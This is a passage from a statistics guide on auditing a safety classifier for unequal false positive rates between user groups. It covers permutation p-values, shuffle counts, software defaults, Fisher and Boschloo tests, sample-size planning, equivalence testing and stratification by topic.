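With the data in the example, two auditors could follow this rule correctly and reach opposite conclusions, and a company that disliked the result could ask for another draw. Hemerik and Goeman acknowledge that randomized tests are less reproducible, but they don't object to the extra randomness in itself, since a test with random shuffles already depends on chance. However, an auditor can make the randomness from shuffling as small as necessary by adding shuffles, while no amount of computing will settle a borderline case that the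 rule leaves to a random draw. Auditors therefore have a good reason to avoid the rule.

### Random shuffles and the extra one

Many statistics, such as a studentized gap in AUC, have no formula like Fisher's. For these, the auditor has to use a random sample of shuffles, an approach Meyer Dwass first studied in 1957.

The correct p-value is (b + 1) / (m + 1), where m is the number of shuffles and b is the number at least as extreme as the real data. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real arrangement as one of the shuffles. Many textbooks recommend b/m, which is an unbiased estimate of the p-value that a full list of arrangements would give, but Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that it raises too many false alarms.

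To see why this works, suppose the null hypothesis is true and there are no ties. Then the real arrangement and each of the m shuffled ones are random draws from the same collection of possible arrangements. The real statistic is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 values, so b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m. The probability of getting b or fewer is (b + 1) / (m + 1), which is the p-value. Ties can only make the test more conservative.

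This argument also depends on the group property, because shuffling the real data must be equivalent to a fresh draw from the same collection. Hemerik and Goeman consider Phipson and Smyth's proof incomplete because it omits this point. They supply the missing step and show that the guarantee holds for any number of shuffles, so a small m may reduce power but doesn't raise the false-alarm rate.

The same reasoning gives the false-alarm rate of the uncorrected version. With no ties, b/m is at or below α with probability

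(⌊mα⌋ + 1) / (m + 1),

where ⌊mα⌋ is mα rounded down. With 100 shuffles and a 5% level, this is 6/101, or 5.9%. With 1,000 shuffles, it is 5.1%. For a single test at the 5% level, the error is minor.

The problem becomes serious at stricter significance levels. When there is no real difference, b/m is still zero with probability 1/(m + 1), and a p-value of zero is significant at every level. Suppose an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons and requires a p-value of 0.0025 or less in each, to keep the overall risk of a false alarm to 5%. With 100 shuffles per comparison, b/m gives a false alarm in about 1% of comparisons, so the chance of at least one is about 18%. Phipson and Smyth came across the problem in genetics, where researchers may test 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes would then get a p-value of exactly zero even if none had any real effect, and no correction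 for multiple testing could remove them.

A full list of arrangements always includes the real one, so its p-value can't be zero. A random sample of arrangements can't provide stronger evidence than the full list, so its p-value shouldn't be zero either. *LiFT* (Vasudevan and Kenthapadi, 2020) reports a p-value of 0.0 for a test of true and false positive rates between men and women, using a model trained on census data. The gaps are large (the false positive rates are 17% for men and 7% for women), and the 0.0 may be rounded. If none of m random shuffles is as extreme as the real data, the p-value to report is 1/(m + 1), along with m.

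When the auditor draws shuffles independently, (b + 1) / (m + 1) is slightly too large, because the real arrangement may turn up among them by chance. Phipson and Smyth give a formula for the exact value. The difference matters only when there are few possible arrangements. For example, two groups of five have 252 arrangements. If none of 100 random shuffles is as extreme as the real data, the exact one-sided p-value is 0.0080 rather than 0.0099.

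### How many shuffles

A p-value from random shuffles varies from one run to the next. If the full list of shuffles would give a p-value of p, the estimate from m random shuffles has a standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p)/m). In the running example, p is 0.0166, so the standard deviation is 0.013 with 99 shuffles, 0.004 with 999 and 0.0013 with 9,999. About one run in 40 would fail to reject at the 5% level with 99 shuffles, and almost none would with 999.

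More shuffles make the p-value more stable, but they can lower the test's power, as Cha, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power*. Many statisticians have assumed that more shuffles increase power, and Phipson and Smyth wrote that they generally should.

This happens because the cut-off for b must be a whole number. At the 5% level, an auditor with 19 shuffles rejects only if b = 0, because 1/20 is exactly 5% and 2/20 is too large. With 38 shuffles the auditor still needs b = 0, since 2/39 is 5.1%, so the extra 19 shuffles only add chances for one to be as extreme as the real data. With 39 shuffles, b = 1 is also enough, because 2/40 is 5%.

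For the running example, the probability of rejecting with these small numbers of shuffles is:

| Shuffles, m | Largest b that rejects at 5% | Probability of rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 73% |
| 38 | 0 | 53% |
| 39 | 1 | 86% |

These probabilities are for one fixed data set. Cha and colleagues show that power averaged over all possible data sets follows the same sawtooth, which continues however large m becomes. At levels of 10%, 5% and 1%, power peaks exactly when (m + 1) × α is a whole number. This is a reason to use 999 or 9,999 shuffles instead of 1,000 or 10,000. The loss from using a round number is small when m is large. By the paper's bound, one extra shuffle lowers power by at most 0.9 percentage points at m = 99 and 0.09 points at m = 9,999.

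Random shuffles can give more power than the full list. In one of the paper's examples, each group has 25 yes-or-no outcomes, and the true rates are 16% and 0%. The full one-sided test at the 5% level rejects with five or more positive outcomes and has a power of 37.1%. Four positive outcomes give a p-value of 0.0549, but a moderate number of random shuffles will sometimes estimate it at below 5%. With 15 outcomes per group, the full test has a power of 20.9%. Random shuffles always have less power in this case, because four positive outcomes give a p-value of 0.0498, which random shuffles often estimate at above 5%. The result takes around a million shuffles to stabilize.

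An auditor shouldn't try to exploit this, because the extra power in the first example comes from luck in borderline cases, as in the randomized test. Cha and colleagues recommend fixing m in advance as part of the test's definition. An auditor who tries several values of m, or several random seeds, and reports the smallest p-value loses the guarantee. If shuffles are slow to compute, sequential methods can stop early once the answer is clear and still control the false-alarm rate, but they need their own stopping rules. Stopping as soon as the ordinary p-value falls below 5% doesn't control that rate.

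For most audits, 9,999 shuffles is a sensible choice. If the p-value might fall very close to the significance level, 99,999 is better and takes little time for simple statistics.

### Software

The simplest way to compare an error rate between two groups is to use a function for Fisher's exact test, such as SciPy's `fisher_exact` or R's `fisher.test`, which is documented in the R Project's *Fisher's Exact Test for Count Data*. Both take the four counts, in the running example 95 and 905 for group A and 65 and 935 for group B. Neither uses random shuffles for a 2×2 table. R offers a simulated p-value only for larger tables, and with the default 2,000 replicates it can't be below about 0.0005.

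For other statistics, SciPy has `permutation_test`, and the Python package permute has `two_sample`. FairLens, a Python package for measuring bias in data, has `permutation_statistic`, which produces the shuffled values, and `resampling_p_value`, which turns them into a p-value. The default settings differ:

| Function | Default direction | Default number of shuffles | Adds one to b and m |
|---|---|---|---|
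| `fisher_exact` | Two-sided | None (uses the formula) | Not needed |
| `fisher.test` | Two-sided | None for two groups and a yes-or-no outcome | Not needed |
| `permutation_test` | Two-sided | 9,999 | Yes |
| `two_sample` | One-sided (first group higher) | 100,000 | Yes |
| `permutation_statistic` with `resampling_p_value` | Two-sided | 100 | No |

By default, permute returns a one-sided p-value. In the running example, this is about half the two-sided p-value if group A comes first and close to 1 if group B comes first.

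SciPy's `permutation_test` lists every arrangement if `n_resamples`, the number of shuffles requested, is at least the number of arrangements. The default of 9,999 is less than the 12,870 arrangements in the 16-message example, so the function uses random shuffles unless the auditor raises `n_resamples` to at least 12,870. Setting it to infinity always gives the full list. The function calculates a two-sided p-value by doubling the smaller one-sided p-value. An auditor who uses the absolute gap as the statistic should therefore choose the "greater" option, because the two-sided default would double a p-value that already covers both directions, turning 0.0166 into 0.033 in the example.

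Ties are another source of error. In the running example, arrangements with exactly 95 flags in group A contribute about 0.0031 of the one-sided p-value of 0.0083. If rounding makes the computed gap for some of these arrangements slightly smaller than the observed gap, the p-value is too low. SciPy guards against this by treating nearly equal values as equal, while permute and FairLens compare the values directly. Using the number of flags as the statistic avoids the problem in all three.

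FairLens needs more care because its p-value is b/m, which can easily be zero with the default 100 shuffles. Its "less" option also leaves out ties. If an auditor entered the 16-message example with group B first and chose that option, the function would count only the arrangements with all six flags in group A. The p-value would average 0.0035 instead of 0.059, so a non-significant result would appear highly significant.

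The package's user guide contains a different mistake. FairLens' *Significance Tests* compares average risk scores for men and women in COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants. It draws 100 shuffles, whose gaps all lie between −0.035 and 0.031, and then 100 bootstrap samples, whose gaps lie between 0.22 and 0.33. The example calculates the p-value from the bootstrap gaps and gets 0.53. Bootstrap samples keep the two groups separate, so their gaps centre on the observed gap instead of zero, and about half will exceed the observed gap however large the real difference is. With the shuffled gaps, the p-value would be 1/101, or 0.0099.

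Shuffling millions of records is slow, which is a further practical problem for large platforms. Vasudevan and Kenthapadi first tried spreading the shuffles over many machines, but this slowed the computation significantly. They then chose to run the test on a random sample on one machine, since about 100,000 records gave enough power. For a single error rate, an auditor needs neither approach, because Fisher's test uses only the four counts, however many messages there are.

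An auditor can check whichever function they use on the 16-message example. The one-sided p-value should be 0.059 and the two-sided one 0.119, or close to these with random shuffles. The auditor should report the software version, the statistic, the direction, m and the random seed, so that others with the same data can reproduce the p-value.

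## Sample size, power and the size of the gap

In the running example, Fisher's test rejects equal false positive rates on 2,000 messages. With 16 messages, it does not reject them, even though the gap is 50 percentage points. The main reason is lack of data, but Fisher's test also rejects truly equal rates less often than the auditor allows, which reduces its power. Other exact tests recover some of that power.

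### How conservative Fisher's test is

Baas, Racah and colleagues (2025), in *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests*, calculated the actual false-alarm rate of Fisher's test for a clinical trial that compared how often a type of rash occurred in groups of 148 and 132 people. The test was one-sided at the 2.5% level. If half the people in each group got the rash, the test would raise a false alarm 1.90% of the time. The false-alarm rate falls to 1.21% if 5.4% of each group get the rash, and to 0.35% if 1.5% do, which is a seventh of what the level allows. When an outcome is rare, there are few cases to divide between the groups, so the p-value can take only a few values. The same problem arises when comparing a safety classifier's false positive rates between groups if those rates are low.

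Fisher's test can have much lower power than another exact test. With 150 people per group and true error rates of 1% and 7%, it detects the difference 70% of the time, while an exact test that Baas and colleagues designed to maximize average power detects it 80% of the time. Averaged over all pairs of true rates, that test's advantage in power shrinks from 9.8 percentage points with 10 people per group to 1.1 points with 150.

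### Barnard's test, Boschloo's test and the mid-p

Fisher's test compares the data only with tables that have the same total number of flags, while an unconditional test considers every table that the two groups could have produced. George Barnard proposed the unconditional test in 1945. *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables* (Yates, 1984) recounts his example, in which each group has three members, and all three in one group have the outcome while none in the other do. Fisher's one-sided p-value is 1/20. But if both groups have the same true rate r, the probability of this table is r³(1 − r)³, which is at most 1/64.

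For flags, an unconditional test works as follows:

1. Choose a statistic that ranks every possible table from least to most extreme, such as the gap divided by its standard error.
2. Pick a shared false positive rate, r. Add up the probabilities of all tables at least as extreme as the real one, treating every message as an independent draw with probability r of a flag.
3. Repeat this for every r from 0 to 1. The largest total is the p-value.

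The auditor doesn't know the true r, but the test is exact because taking the largest total covers every possible r. Many people call any test of this kind Barnard's test. Barnard's own version, the CSM test, builds the ranking one step at a time. It starts with the two most extreme tables, in which the classifier flags everything in one group and nothing in the other. At each later step, it adds the table that gives the lowest p-value, considering a table only after every table with a plainly larger gap has been included.

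Boschloo's test is an unconditional test that uses Fisher's p-value as the statistic in step 1. Its p-value is never larger than Fisher's. For example, if Fisher's p-value is 0.06, Boschloo's is the highest probability, over all values of r, of getting a Fisher p-value of 0.06 or less. Because Fisher's test is exact, that probability is at most 0.06 and usually smaller.

The mid-p is a simpler adjustment that counts only half the probability of tables exactly as extreme as the real one. In the 16-message example, five flags in group A and one in group B gave a one-sided p-value of (45 + 720) / 12,870, or 0.059. The mid-p is (45 + 360) / 12,870, or 0.031. A mid-p test is not exact, so its false-alarm rate can exceed the chosen level. At the 5% level, the one-sided test rejects for this table, so its false-alarm rate is 5.9% among samples of this size with six flags.

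| Test | Two-sided p-value, 16 messages | Two-sided p-value, running example | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.119 | 0.0166 | Yes |
| Boschloo | 0.053 | about 0.015 | Yes |
| Mid-p | 0.063 | 0.0135 | No |

Mid-p tests rarely exceed the stated level by much. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* examined a mid-p test for paired data in 9,595 scenarios and found none in which the false-alarm rate exceeded the level. However, this result concerns a different test, and checking scenarios doesn't prove that the rate never exceeds the level. Baas and colleagues recommend Fisher's mid-p for large samples if a false-alarm rate slightly above the level is acceptable.

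Some unconditional tests are less powerful than Fisher's. Baas and colleagues compared several tests for a group of 20 with a true rate of 1% and a group of 80 with a true rate of 21%. Fisher's test had a power of 53% and Boschloo's 69%, but an unconditional test that ranked tables by the usual z statistic had 44%. A few tables with very small r can produce a high total in step 3, which raises the p-value for everything else. A common remedy, from Berger and Boos, is to search only the values of r in a very wide confidence interval and add the small chance that the interval is wrong to the p-value.

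Another way to recover power is to keep Fisher's p-value and relax the cut-off. In *How conservative is Fisher's exact test?*, Crans and Shuster (2008) calculated how far above 0.05 the cut-off can go before the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5%, for groups of up to 125. This has the same logic as Boschloo's test at a fixed level.

SciPy provides both unconditional tests, as `barnard_exact` and `boschloo_exact`. For an audit with few flags, Boschloo's test is a good default because it is never less powerful than Fisher's. The auditor should choose the test before seeing the results.

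### The dispute over conditioning

Statisticians have argued since the 1940s about whether a test should treat the total number of flags as fixed. Critics of Fisher's test point out that nobody fixes the total in advance, and that treating it as fixed wastes power. D'Agostino et al. (1988), in *The Appropriateness of Some Common Procedures*, called the test "extremely conservative" and preferred ordinary large-sample tests even for small samples. Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake (2009), in *Recommended tests for association in 2×2 tables*, favour unconditional tests, which keep the guarantee and are generally more powerful in small and moderate samples. Baas and colleagues favour moving away from Fisher's test in small samples, except when the analysis is based on random assignment.

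Yates defends Fisher's test by arguing that the total gives almost no information about whether the groups differ, but a good deal about how much we can learn from the sample. Choi, Blume and Dupont (2015), in *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, illustrate the principle with researchers who apply for a grant to study 200 patients. They may get nothing. If they get the grant, they analyse the 200 patients they have, and it would make no sense to adjust the results for the chance that the study might not have happened.

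In another example from Yates, a bettor draws five items from each of two populations in which half the items are red. The chance that the first sample has at least three more red items than the second is 5.5% on average, but it depends on the total number of red items drawn. It is 10.3% if the total is five, 2.4% if it is four or six, and zero if it is two. Someone who knows the total, as an auditor always does, would be foolish to bet at the average odds.

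The same thing happens with flags. Suppose each group has eight benign messages and the auditor uses a one-sided Boschloo's test at the 5% level. If there are three flags, all in group A, the test rejects with a p-value of about 0.04. Yet when three flags fall at random among the 16 messages, all three land in group A 10% of the time. The test's false-alarm rate still stays below 5% when averaged over all totals, because it is much lower for other totals (1.3% with five flags, for example). The dispute is mainly about whether this is a sensible use of spare false-alarm risk or a misleading result for the sample at hand.

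In 1949 Barnard changed sides and accepted that only tables with the observed total should count. Yates thought much of the remaining disagreement came from excessive attachment to fixed significance levels, and he wanted researchers to report p-values instead of decisions. Choi and colleagues find that conditioning often loses almost no information, and that the difficulty comes from how few values the p-value can take. In their example, which compares one success in ten with five in ten, common methods give p-values from 0.049 to 0.143.

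Unconditional tests can also behave oddly when an observation is added. Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, describe one that gives a p-value of 0.0496 for five successes in nine against seven in seven. Adding an eighth observation to the second group raises the p-value to 0.051 if the observation is a success and to 0.172 if it is a failure.

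An unconditional test assumes that each group's flags are independent draws at a constant rate, while a permutation test assumes only exchangeability. Routledge (1992), in *Resolving the conflict over Fisher's exact test*, argues that the assumption of independent draws at a constant rate is often unrealistic, and that Fisher's test is less conservative when that assumption fails. An auditor who must make a yes-or-no decision from a few dozen independent messages has good reason to prefer Boschloo's test. With over a hundred flags, as in the running example, the choice of test hardly matters.

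### How many messages an audit needs

An auditor can estimate the necessary sample size from the normal approximation. Let p_A and p_B be the true false positive rates, Δ the gap between them, and n the number of benign messages in each group. The standard error of the observed gap is

SE = √([p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / n).

A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the observed gap is more than about 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed gap varies around Δ, and it has an 80% chance of being above a point 0.84 standard errors below Δ. So for 80% power, that point has to be at the cut-off, which means Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

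n = 7.85 × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / Δ².

To tell 5% from 7%, the sum in brackets is 0.0475 + 0.0651 = 0.1126, and Δ² is 0.0004, so n is about 2,200.

Fisher's test needs slightly more messages because it is conservative. It behaves roughly as if the observed gap were smaller by 1/n, and adding 2/Δ messages to each group makes up for this.

| True false positive rates | Messages per group, from the formula | Messages per group, Fisher's test |
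|---|---|---|
| 6.5% and 9.5% | 1,280 | 1,350 |
| 5% and 7% | 2,200 | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 25,500 |
| 0.05% and 0.1% | 47,000 | 51,000 |

The last row starts from the 0.05% of production traffic that the misuse classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused. That figure includes any justified refusals, but if nearly all the traffic was benign, the false positive rate can't have been much higher. To find out whether the classifier was twice as likely to refuse one group's benign requests, an auditor would need about 100,000 requests with reference labels.

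When flags are rare, the formula for detecting a doubling simplifies to about 23.5 divided by the lower rate. Whatever that rate is, the audit must therefore be large enough to expect about 24 flags in one group and 47 in the other. An auditor can quickly check a planned audit's size by comparing its expected flags with these numbers.

False negative rates are usually higher than false positive rates, so comparing them between groups takes fewer messages. About 290 truly harmful messages per group are enough to distinguish a false negative rate of 20% from one of 30%, although finding that many may be harder than finding thousands of benign ones.

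All these figures assume independent messages, so an audit needs more messages if many come from the same users. The figures also give the power before the auditor knows the total number of flags. *The Comparison of the Unconditional and Conditional Exact Power* points out that once the auditor knows this total, the power of Fisher's test depends on it and may be lower than planned.

The running example was slightly too small by this standard. If the true rates were 9.5% and 6.5%, Fisher's test would have about 67% power with 1,000 messages per group, so about one such audit in three would miss the gap.

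Underpowered audits also exaggerate the gaps they find. Suppose the true error rates are 5% and 7%, with 500 messages in each group. The standard error is 1.5 points, so the observed gap has to be about 2.9 points to be significant. Power is about 25%, and every significant result overstates the true gap of 2 points by about 45% or more.

*Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) found that data sets for measuring bias in language models were too small to detect any but the most egregious cases. To show with 95% confidence that a system with a 5% accuracy gap is biased, a researcher would need 3.8 times as many examples as there are in WinoBias, the largest data set of its kind at the time. The calculation uses Bernstein bounds, which tend to be wider than intervals designed for yes-or-no outcomes, so a method with narrower intervals would probably need fewer examples.

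### What unequal groups cost

If the two false positive rates are similar, the variance of the gap is proportional to 1/n_A + 1/n_B. For a given total, this is smallest when the groups are equal. If the smaller group supplies a share f of the messages, the total has to grow by a factor of 1 / (4f(1 − f)). To tell 5% from 7% at 80% power, the formula gives approximately:

| Smaller group's share | Messages from the smaller group | Total messages |
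|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,200 | 4,400 |
| 20% | 1,400 | 6,900 |
| 10% | 1,200 | 12,300 |
| 5% | 1,150 | 23,300 |

A random sample of all traffic will contain few messages from a small population. An auditor who is paying for reviews should therefore sample the same number of messages from each group. This doesn't bias the comparison, since each group's false positive rate depends only on that group's messages.

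If the smaller group can't be enlarged, adding messages from the larger group increases power, but by less and less. The smaller group needs roughly 1,100 messages however large the other group is, which is half of what it would need if the groups were equal in size. A group with only 300 benign messages is too small to test for a 2-point gap at these rates.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

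Suppose the auditor in the running example had collected only 200 messages per group and found the same rates, with 19 flags in group A and 13 in group B. The gap would still be 3 points, but Fisher's two-sided p-value would be about 0.36. A company might report that the audit found no significant difference, and a reader might take this to mean that the classifier treats the groups equally.

The data don't show that the groups' error rates are equal. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −2.3 to 8.3 points, so the results are compatible with no gap and with one of 8 points. If the true gap were 3 points, Fisher's test would miss it about 85% of the time at this sample size. A company could get a non-significant result nearly every time by keeping its audits small.

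Calculating power from the observed gap adds nothing, since the result mostly restates the p-value. Before collecting data, the auditor should choose the smallest gap that would matter. The auditor should also report a confidence interval for the gap, whatever the p-value is.

### Confidence intervals from inverted tests

For the running example, the standard error of the gap is √(0.0950 × 0.9050 / 1,000 + 0.0650 × 0.9350 / 1,000), or 1.21 points. The gap is 3 points, so the approximate 95% interval is 3 ± 1.96 × 1.21, or about 0.6 to 5.4 points. The classifier very probably flags group A's benign messages more often, but the excess could be trivial or quite serious.

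The odds ratio also measures the gap. The odds of a flag are the number of flagged messages divided by the number not flagged, so the odds ratio is (95/905) / (65/935), or about 1.5. When flags are rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the two rates.

An auditor can build an exact interval for the odds ratio by inverting a test. The auditor tests whether each candidate value could be the true one, and the interval consists of the values that the test does not reject. If each test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time.

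To test an odds ratio of ψ, the auditor needs to know how the flags would fall if ψ were true. Given K flags in total, the probability that k of them are in group A is proportional to

C(n_A, k) × C(n_B, K − k) × ψ^k.

This is Fisher's noncentral hypergeometric distribution, which at ψ = 1 becomes the ordinary hypergeometric distribution used in Fisher's test. The lower end of the 95% interval is the ψ at which the chance of 95 or more flags in group A is 2.5%, and the upper end is the ψ at which the chance of 95 or fewer is 2.5%. In the running example, the interval is about 1.1 to 2.1. In the 16-message example, where the sample odds ratio is 11.7, it is about 0.7 to 630.

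The formula depends on the false positive rates only through their odds ratio, which is why conditioning on the total works so well. The difference between two rates has no such formula, so an exact interval for it normally comes from inverting an unconditional test. Fay and Hunsberger describe an alternative called the melded interval, which combines an exact interval for each group and always agrees with Fisher's one-sided test about whether there is a gap. In the running example, the melded interval is about 0.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Extensive calculations support its 95% guarantee, but nobody had proved it when Fay and Hunsberger wrote.

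A confidence interval and a p-value can contradict each other if they come from different tests. R's `fisher.test` calculates its two-sided p-value by adding up the probabilities of all tables no more probable than the observed one, but gets its interval from two one-sided tests. Fay and Hunsberger give an example with 7 successes in 262 against 30 in 494. The two-sided p-value is 0.04996, just significant at the 5% level, yet odds ratios of 0.99 and 1.01 are not rejected at that level. They recommend intervals that allow at most 2.5% error at each end, because most people who find a gap also want to say which group is worse off. The matching p-value is twice the smaller one-sided p-value.

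### Showing that a gap is small

If a company wants to show that its classifier treats two groups about equally, the auditor needs to reverse the hypotheses. The auditor chooses a margin, the largest gap they would tolerate, and makes the null hypothesis that the true gap is at least that large. Rejecting it is evidence that the gap is smaller than the margin.

An equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests. The null hypothesis of the first is that group A's false positive rate exceeds group B's by at least the margin, and the null hypothesis of the second is the reverse. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the auditor concludes that the gap is within the margin. The auditor doesn't need to correct for running two tests. If the gap is not within the margin, one of the null hypotheses is true, and a wrong conclusion requires rejecting it, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.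 A non-inferiority test uses only one direction, for example to show that group A is not flagged much more often than group B.

In the running example, the normal approximation gives a p-value of about 0.007 for the hypothesis that group A's rate is at least 6 points higher. With a 6-point margin, the auditor can therefore conclude that the gap is real but smaller than 6 points. An equivalence test with a 2-point margin cannot succeed, because the observed gap is larger than 2 points.

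Shuffling can't provide the p-value for such a test. If the true gap is 6 points, the two groups' outcomes come from different distributions, so they aren't exchangeable. Shuffling the labels produces data with no gap on average, but the test needs a comparison with data that has a 6-point gap. With continuous scores, the auditor could subtract the margin from every score in group A and then shuffle, if the null hypothesis is that the groups' distributions differ only by that shift. This doesn't work with flags, because subtracting 0.06 from group A's 1s and 0s turns them into 0.94 and −0.06, values that never occur in group B.

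One replacement is a conditional test on the odds ratio, ψ. The auditor chooses a value of ψ as the margin and uses the noncentral hypergeometric distribution with that value. To test whether the true odds ratio is 2 or more in the running example, the auditor calculates the chance of 95 or fewer flags in group A when ψ = 2. This p-value is about 0.056, so the auditor can't quite rule out an odds ratio of 2 at the 5% level. For an odds ratio of 2.5, the p-value is about 0.002. The test is exact for independent messages, and it works like a shuffle in which an arrangement with k flags in group A has weight ψ^k instead of equal weight.

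An odds ratio can be hard to interpret as a margin, because the gap it allows depends on the starting rate. An odds ratio of 2 allows a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, but also one from 8% to 14.8%.

If the margin must be in percentage points, the auditor can use an unconditional test on the difference. The steps are the same as for Barnard's test, except that in step 2 the auditor gives group B a rate of r and group A a rate of r plus the margin. The p-value is again the largest total over all possible values of r. The test is exact if more flags in group A, or fewer in group B, never make a table count as stronger evidence that the gap is small.

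The popular score statistic depends on the margin, so changing the margin can change how it ranks the tables. Fay and Hunsberger cite an example with failure rates of 130 in 248 on a control treatment and 76 in 170 on a new one. The p-value for showing that the new treatment is worse by less than 2.5 percentage points is 0.0226. For a margin of 2.6 percentage points, which should be easier to meet, it rises to 0.0240. A ranking that doesn't depend on the margin avoids this problem.

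Showing that a gap is small often takes more data than detecting a gap. Suppose the auditor wants 80% power to show that the gap is smaller than a margin of 2 points. If both true rates are 6%, the normal approximation gives about 2,400 messages per group. If the true gap is 1 point, the auditor needs about 7,000 per group, because the test has to distinguish a gap of 1 point from a gap of 2.

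## Holding content fixed with strata and rewritten messages

Two groups can have different false positive rates simply because they write about different things. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 20% of benign messages about medicine and 2% of all other benign messages, whoever wrote them. Medicine accounts for 40% of group A's benign messages and 10% of group B's. The overall rates are then:

- Group A: 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 2% = 9.2%
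- Group B: 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%

With 1,000 benign messages from each group, a test that shuffles the group labels across all 2,000 would almost always reject. The rejection would be correct, because the two FPRs differ, but it wouldn't show whether the classifier treats similar messages differently depending on who wrote them. To find that out, the auditor has to compare messages with similar content, either by sorting real messages into topics or by writing the same message in two ways.

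### When to adjust for topic

Some critics think raw gaps in error rates are nearly useless as evidence of discrimination. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that such gaps mostly reflect each group's mix of easy and hard cases, a problem known as infra-marginality. A classifier with one threshold for everyone makes many of its mistakes on borderline cases, so it makes more mistakes on groups with more borderline cases.

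The paper's main example is the prediction of violent reoffending in Broward County, Florida, where the rearrest rate for violent offences was 21% among black defendants and 12% among white defendants. A risk model predicted about equally well for both groups (AUC 0.76 and 0.75), yet with a shared threshold the FPR was much higher for black defendants. A court could equalize the two rates without obviously becoming fairer, either by holding white defendants to a stricter threshold or by discarding information that separates low-risk from high-risk black defendants until predictions for them were barely better than chance.

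*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Brian Hedden. People in two rooms hold coins with known biases, and an algorithm predicts heads for every coin that favours heads. Suppose half the coins in room 1 land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, while in room 2 the figures are 60% and 40%. Among coins that land tails, the algorithm wrongly predicts heads for 10% in room 1 and 40% in room 2. This hardly seems unfair to the people in room 2, since nobody could have predicted their coins better.

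Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, work out when the best possible predictor would have equal error rates across groups. They find a guarantee in only one of the situations they study, when the model doesn't see group membership and cases with the same true label look alike in both groups. For a safety classifier, the second condition would mean that group A's benign messages resemble group B's, which is false whenever the groups prefer different topics. Pfohl and colleagues want evaluators to state their causal assumptions and to supplement group-by-group error rates with comparisons that control for differences between the groups.

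The opposite danger is that an adjustment hides the harm. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many black employees and had little to do with job performance. An analyst who compared only employees with the same education would have found a smaller racial gap, because that comparison removes the effect of the diploma rule. Similarly, in redlining, lenders refused mortgages to people from minority neighbourhoods, so an analyst who controls for neighbourhood finds no discrimination.

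Topic can play the same role as the diploma. When Anthropic's classifier for Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries, a comparison within topics could have shown no gap between user groups, even if one group asked about biology constantly. Retraining later removed many of the blocks, so the difficulty of the topic did not make that error rate unavoidable.

Adjusting for vocabulary is even riskier, because vocabulary often marks a community. Sabadin and colleagues point to a 2021 test of four hate speech detectors, which correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs but almost all harmless profanity. If an auditor put all messages containing slurs into one stratum, the classifier might treat users within it alike while nearly all the wrong flags fell on the communities that have reclaimed those words. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with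 Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) found a similar pattern in training data, a collection of tweets in which most topics were not associated with African American English but some were associated with both that dialect and labels of abuse.

An auditor who holds the whole text fixed will find no gap between groups in any deterministic classifier that uses only the text, even one that flags every message written in one dialect. The auditor therefore has to decide, on grounds other than statistics, which differences in content could justify different error rates.

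Jung and colleagues propose adjusting only for factors relevant to the decision. In their study of 2.2 million police stops in New York, they compared people with a similar estimated risk of carrying a weapon and found substantially larger racial disparities in searches than after a standard adjustment for every recorded variable. For a classifier, reviewers could rate how close each benign message comes to breaking the policy, without seeing the verdict or the writer's group, and analysts could then compare messages with similar ratings.

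Adjusting for topic is reasonable if the policy calls for extra caution on certain topics, such as dual-use biology, but it is a bad choice if the suspected fault is the classifier's reaction to the topic. In most audits it makes sense to report the gap both with and without this adjustment. The unadjusted gap measures how much more often one group's benign messages get flagged, and the adjusted gap helps explain why.

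### Shuffling within topics

A stratified permutation test compares the groups within each topic and then combines the results:

1. Before looking at the flags, assign every benign message to a stratum, such as a topic.
2. Shuffle group labels within each stratum, so that each group keeps its number of messages on every topic.
3. Add up group A's flags across all strata, and compare the total with its values in the shuffled data.

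The null hypothesis is that the two groups have the same FPR within every stratum, though the rate can vary between strata. If messages are independent, the outcomes within a stratum are exchangeable under this hypothesis, so the test is exact. For two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, it is the exact version of the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, available in R as `mantelhaen.test` with `exact = TRUE`.

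Suppose the messages in the running example break down like this:

| | Group A, flagged | Group B, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 70 of 400 (17.5%) | 33 of 200 (16.5%) |
| Everything else | 25 of 600 (4.2%) | 32 of 800 (4.0%) |
| All benign messages | 95 of 1,000 (9.5%) | 65 of 1,000 (6.5%) |

Shuffling within medicine gives group A an average of 103 × 400/600 = 68.7 flags. Shuffling within everything else gives group A an average of 57 × 600/1,400 = 24.4. Group A's expected total is therefore 93.1 flags, and its actual total is 95.

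A stratum with N messages, K of them flagged, contributes a variance of

n_A × n_B × K × (N − K) / (N² × (N − 1)),

where n_A and n_B are the two groups' message counts in that stratum. The two variances add up to about 32.4, for a standard deviation of 5.7 flags. A difference of 1.9 flags is therefore unremarkable. The two-sided p-value is about 0.8, while the test that ignores topic gave 0.0166.

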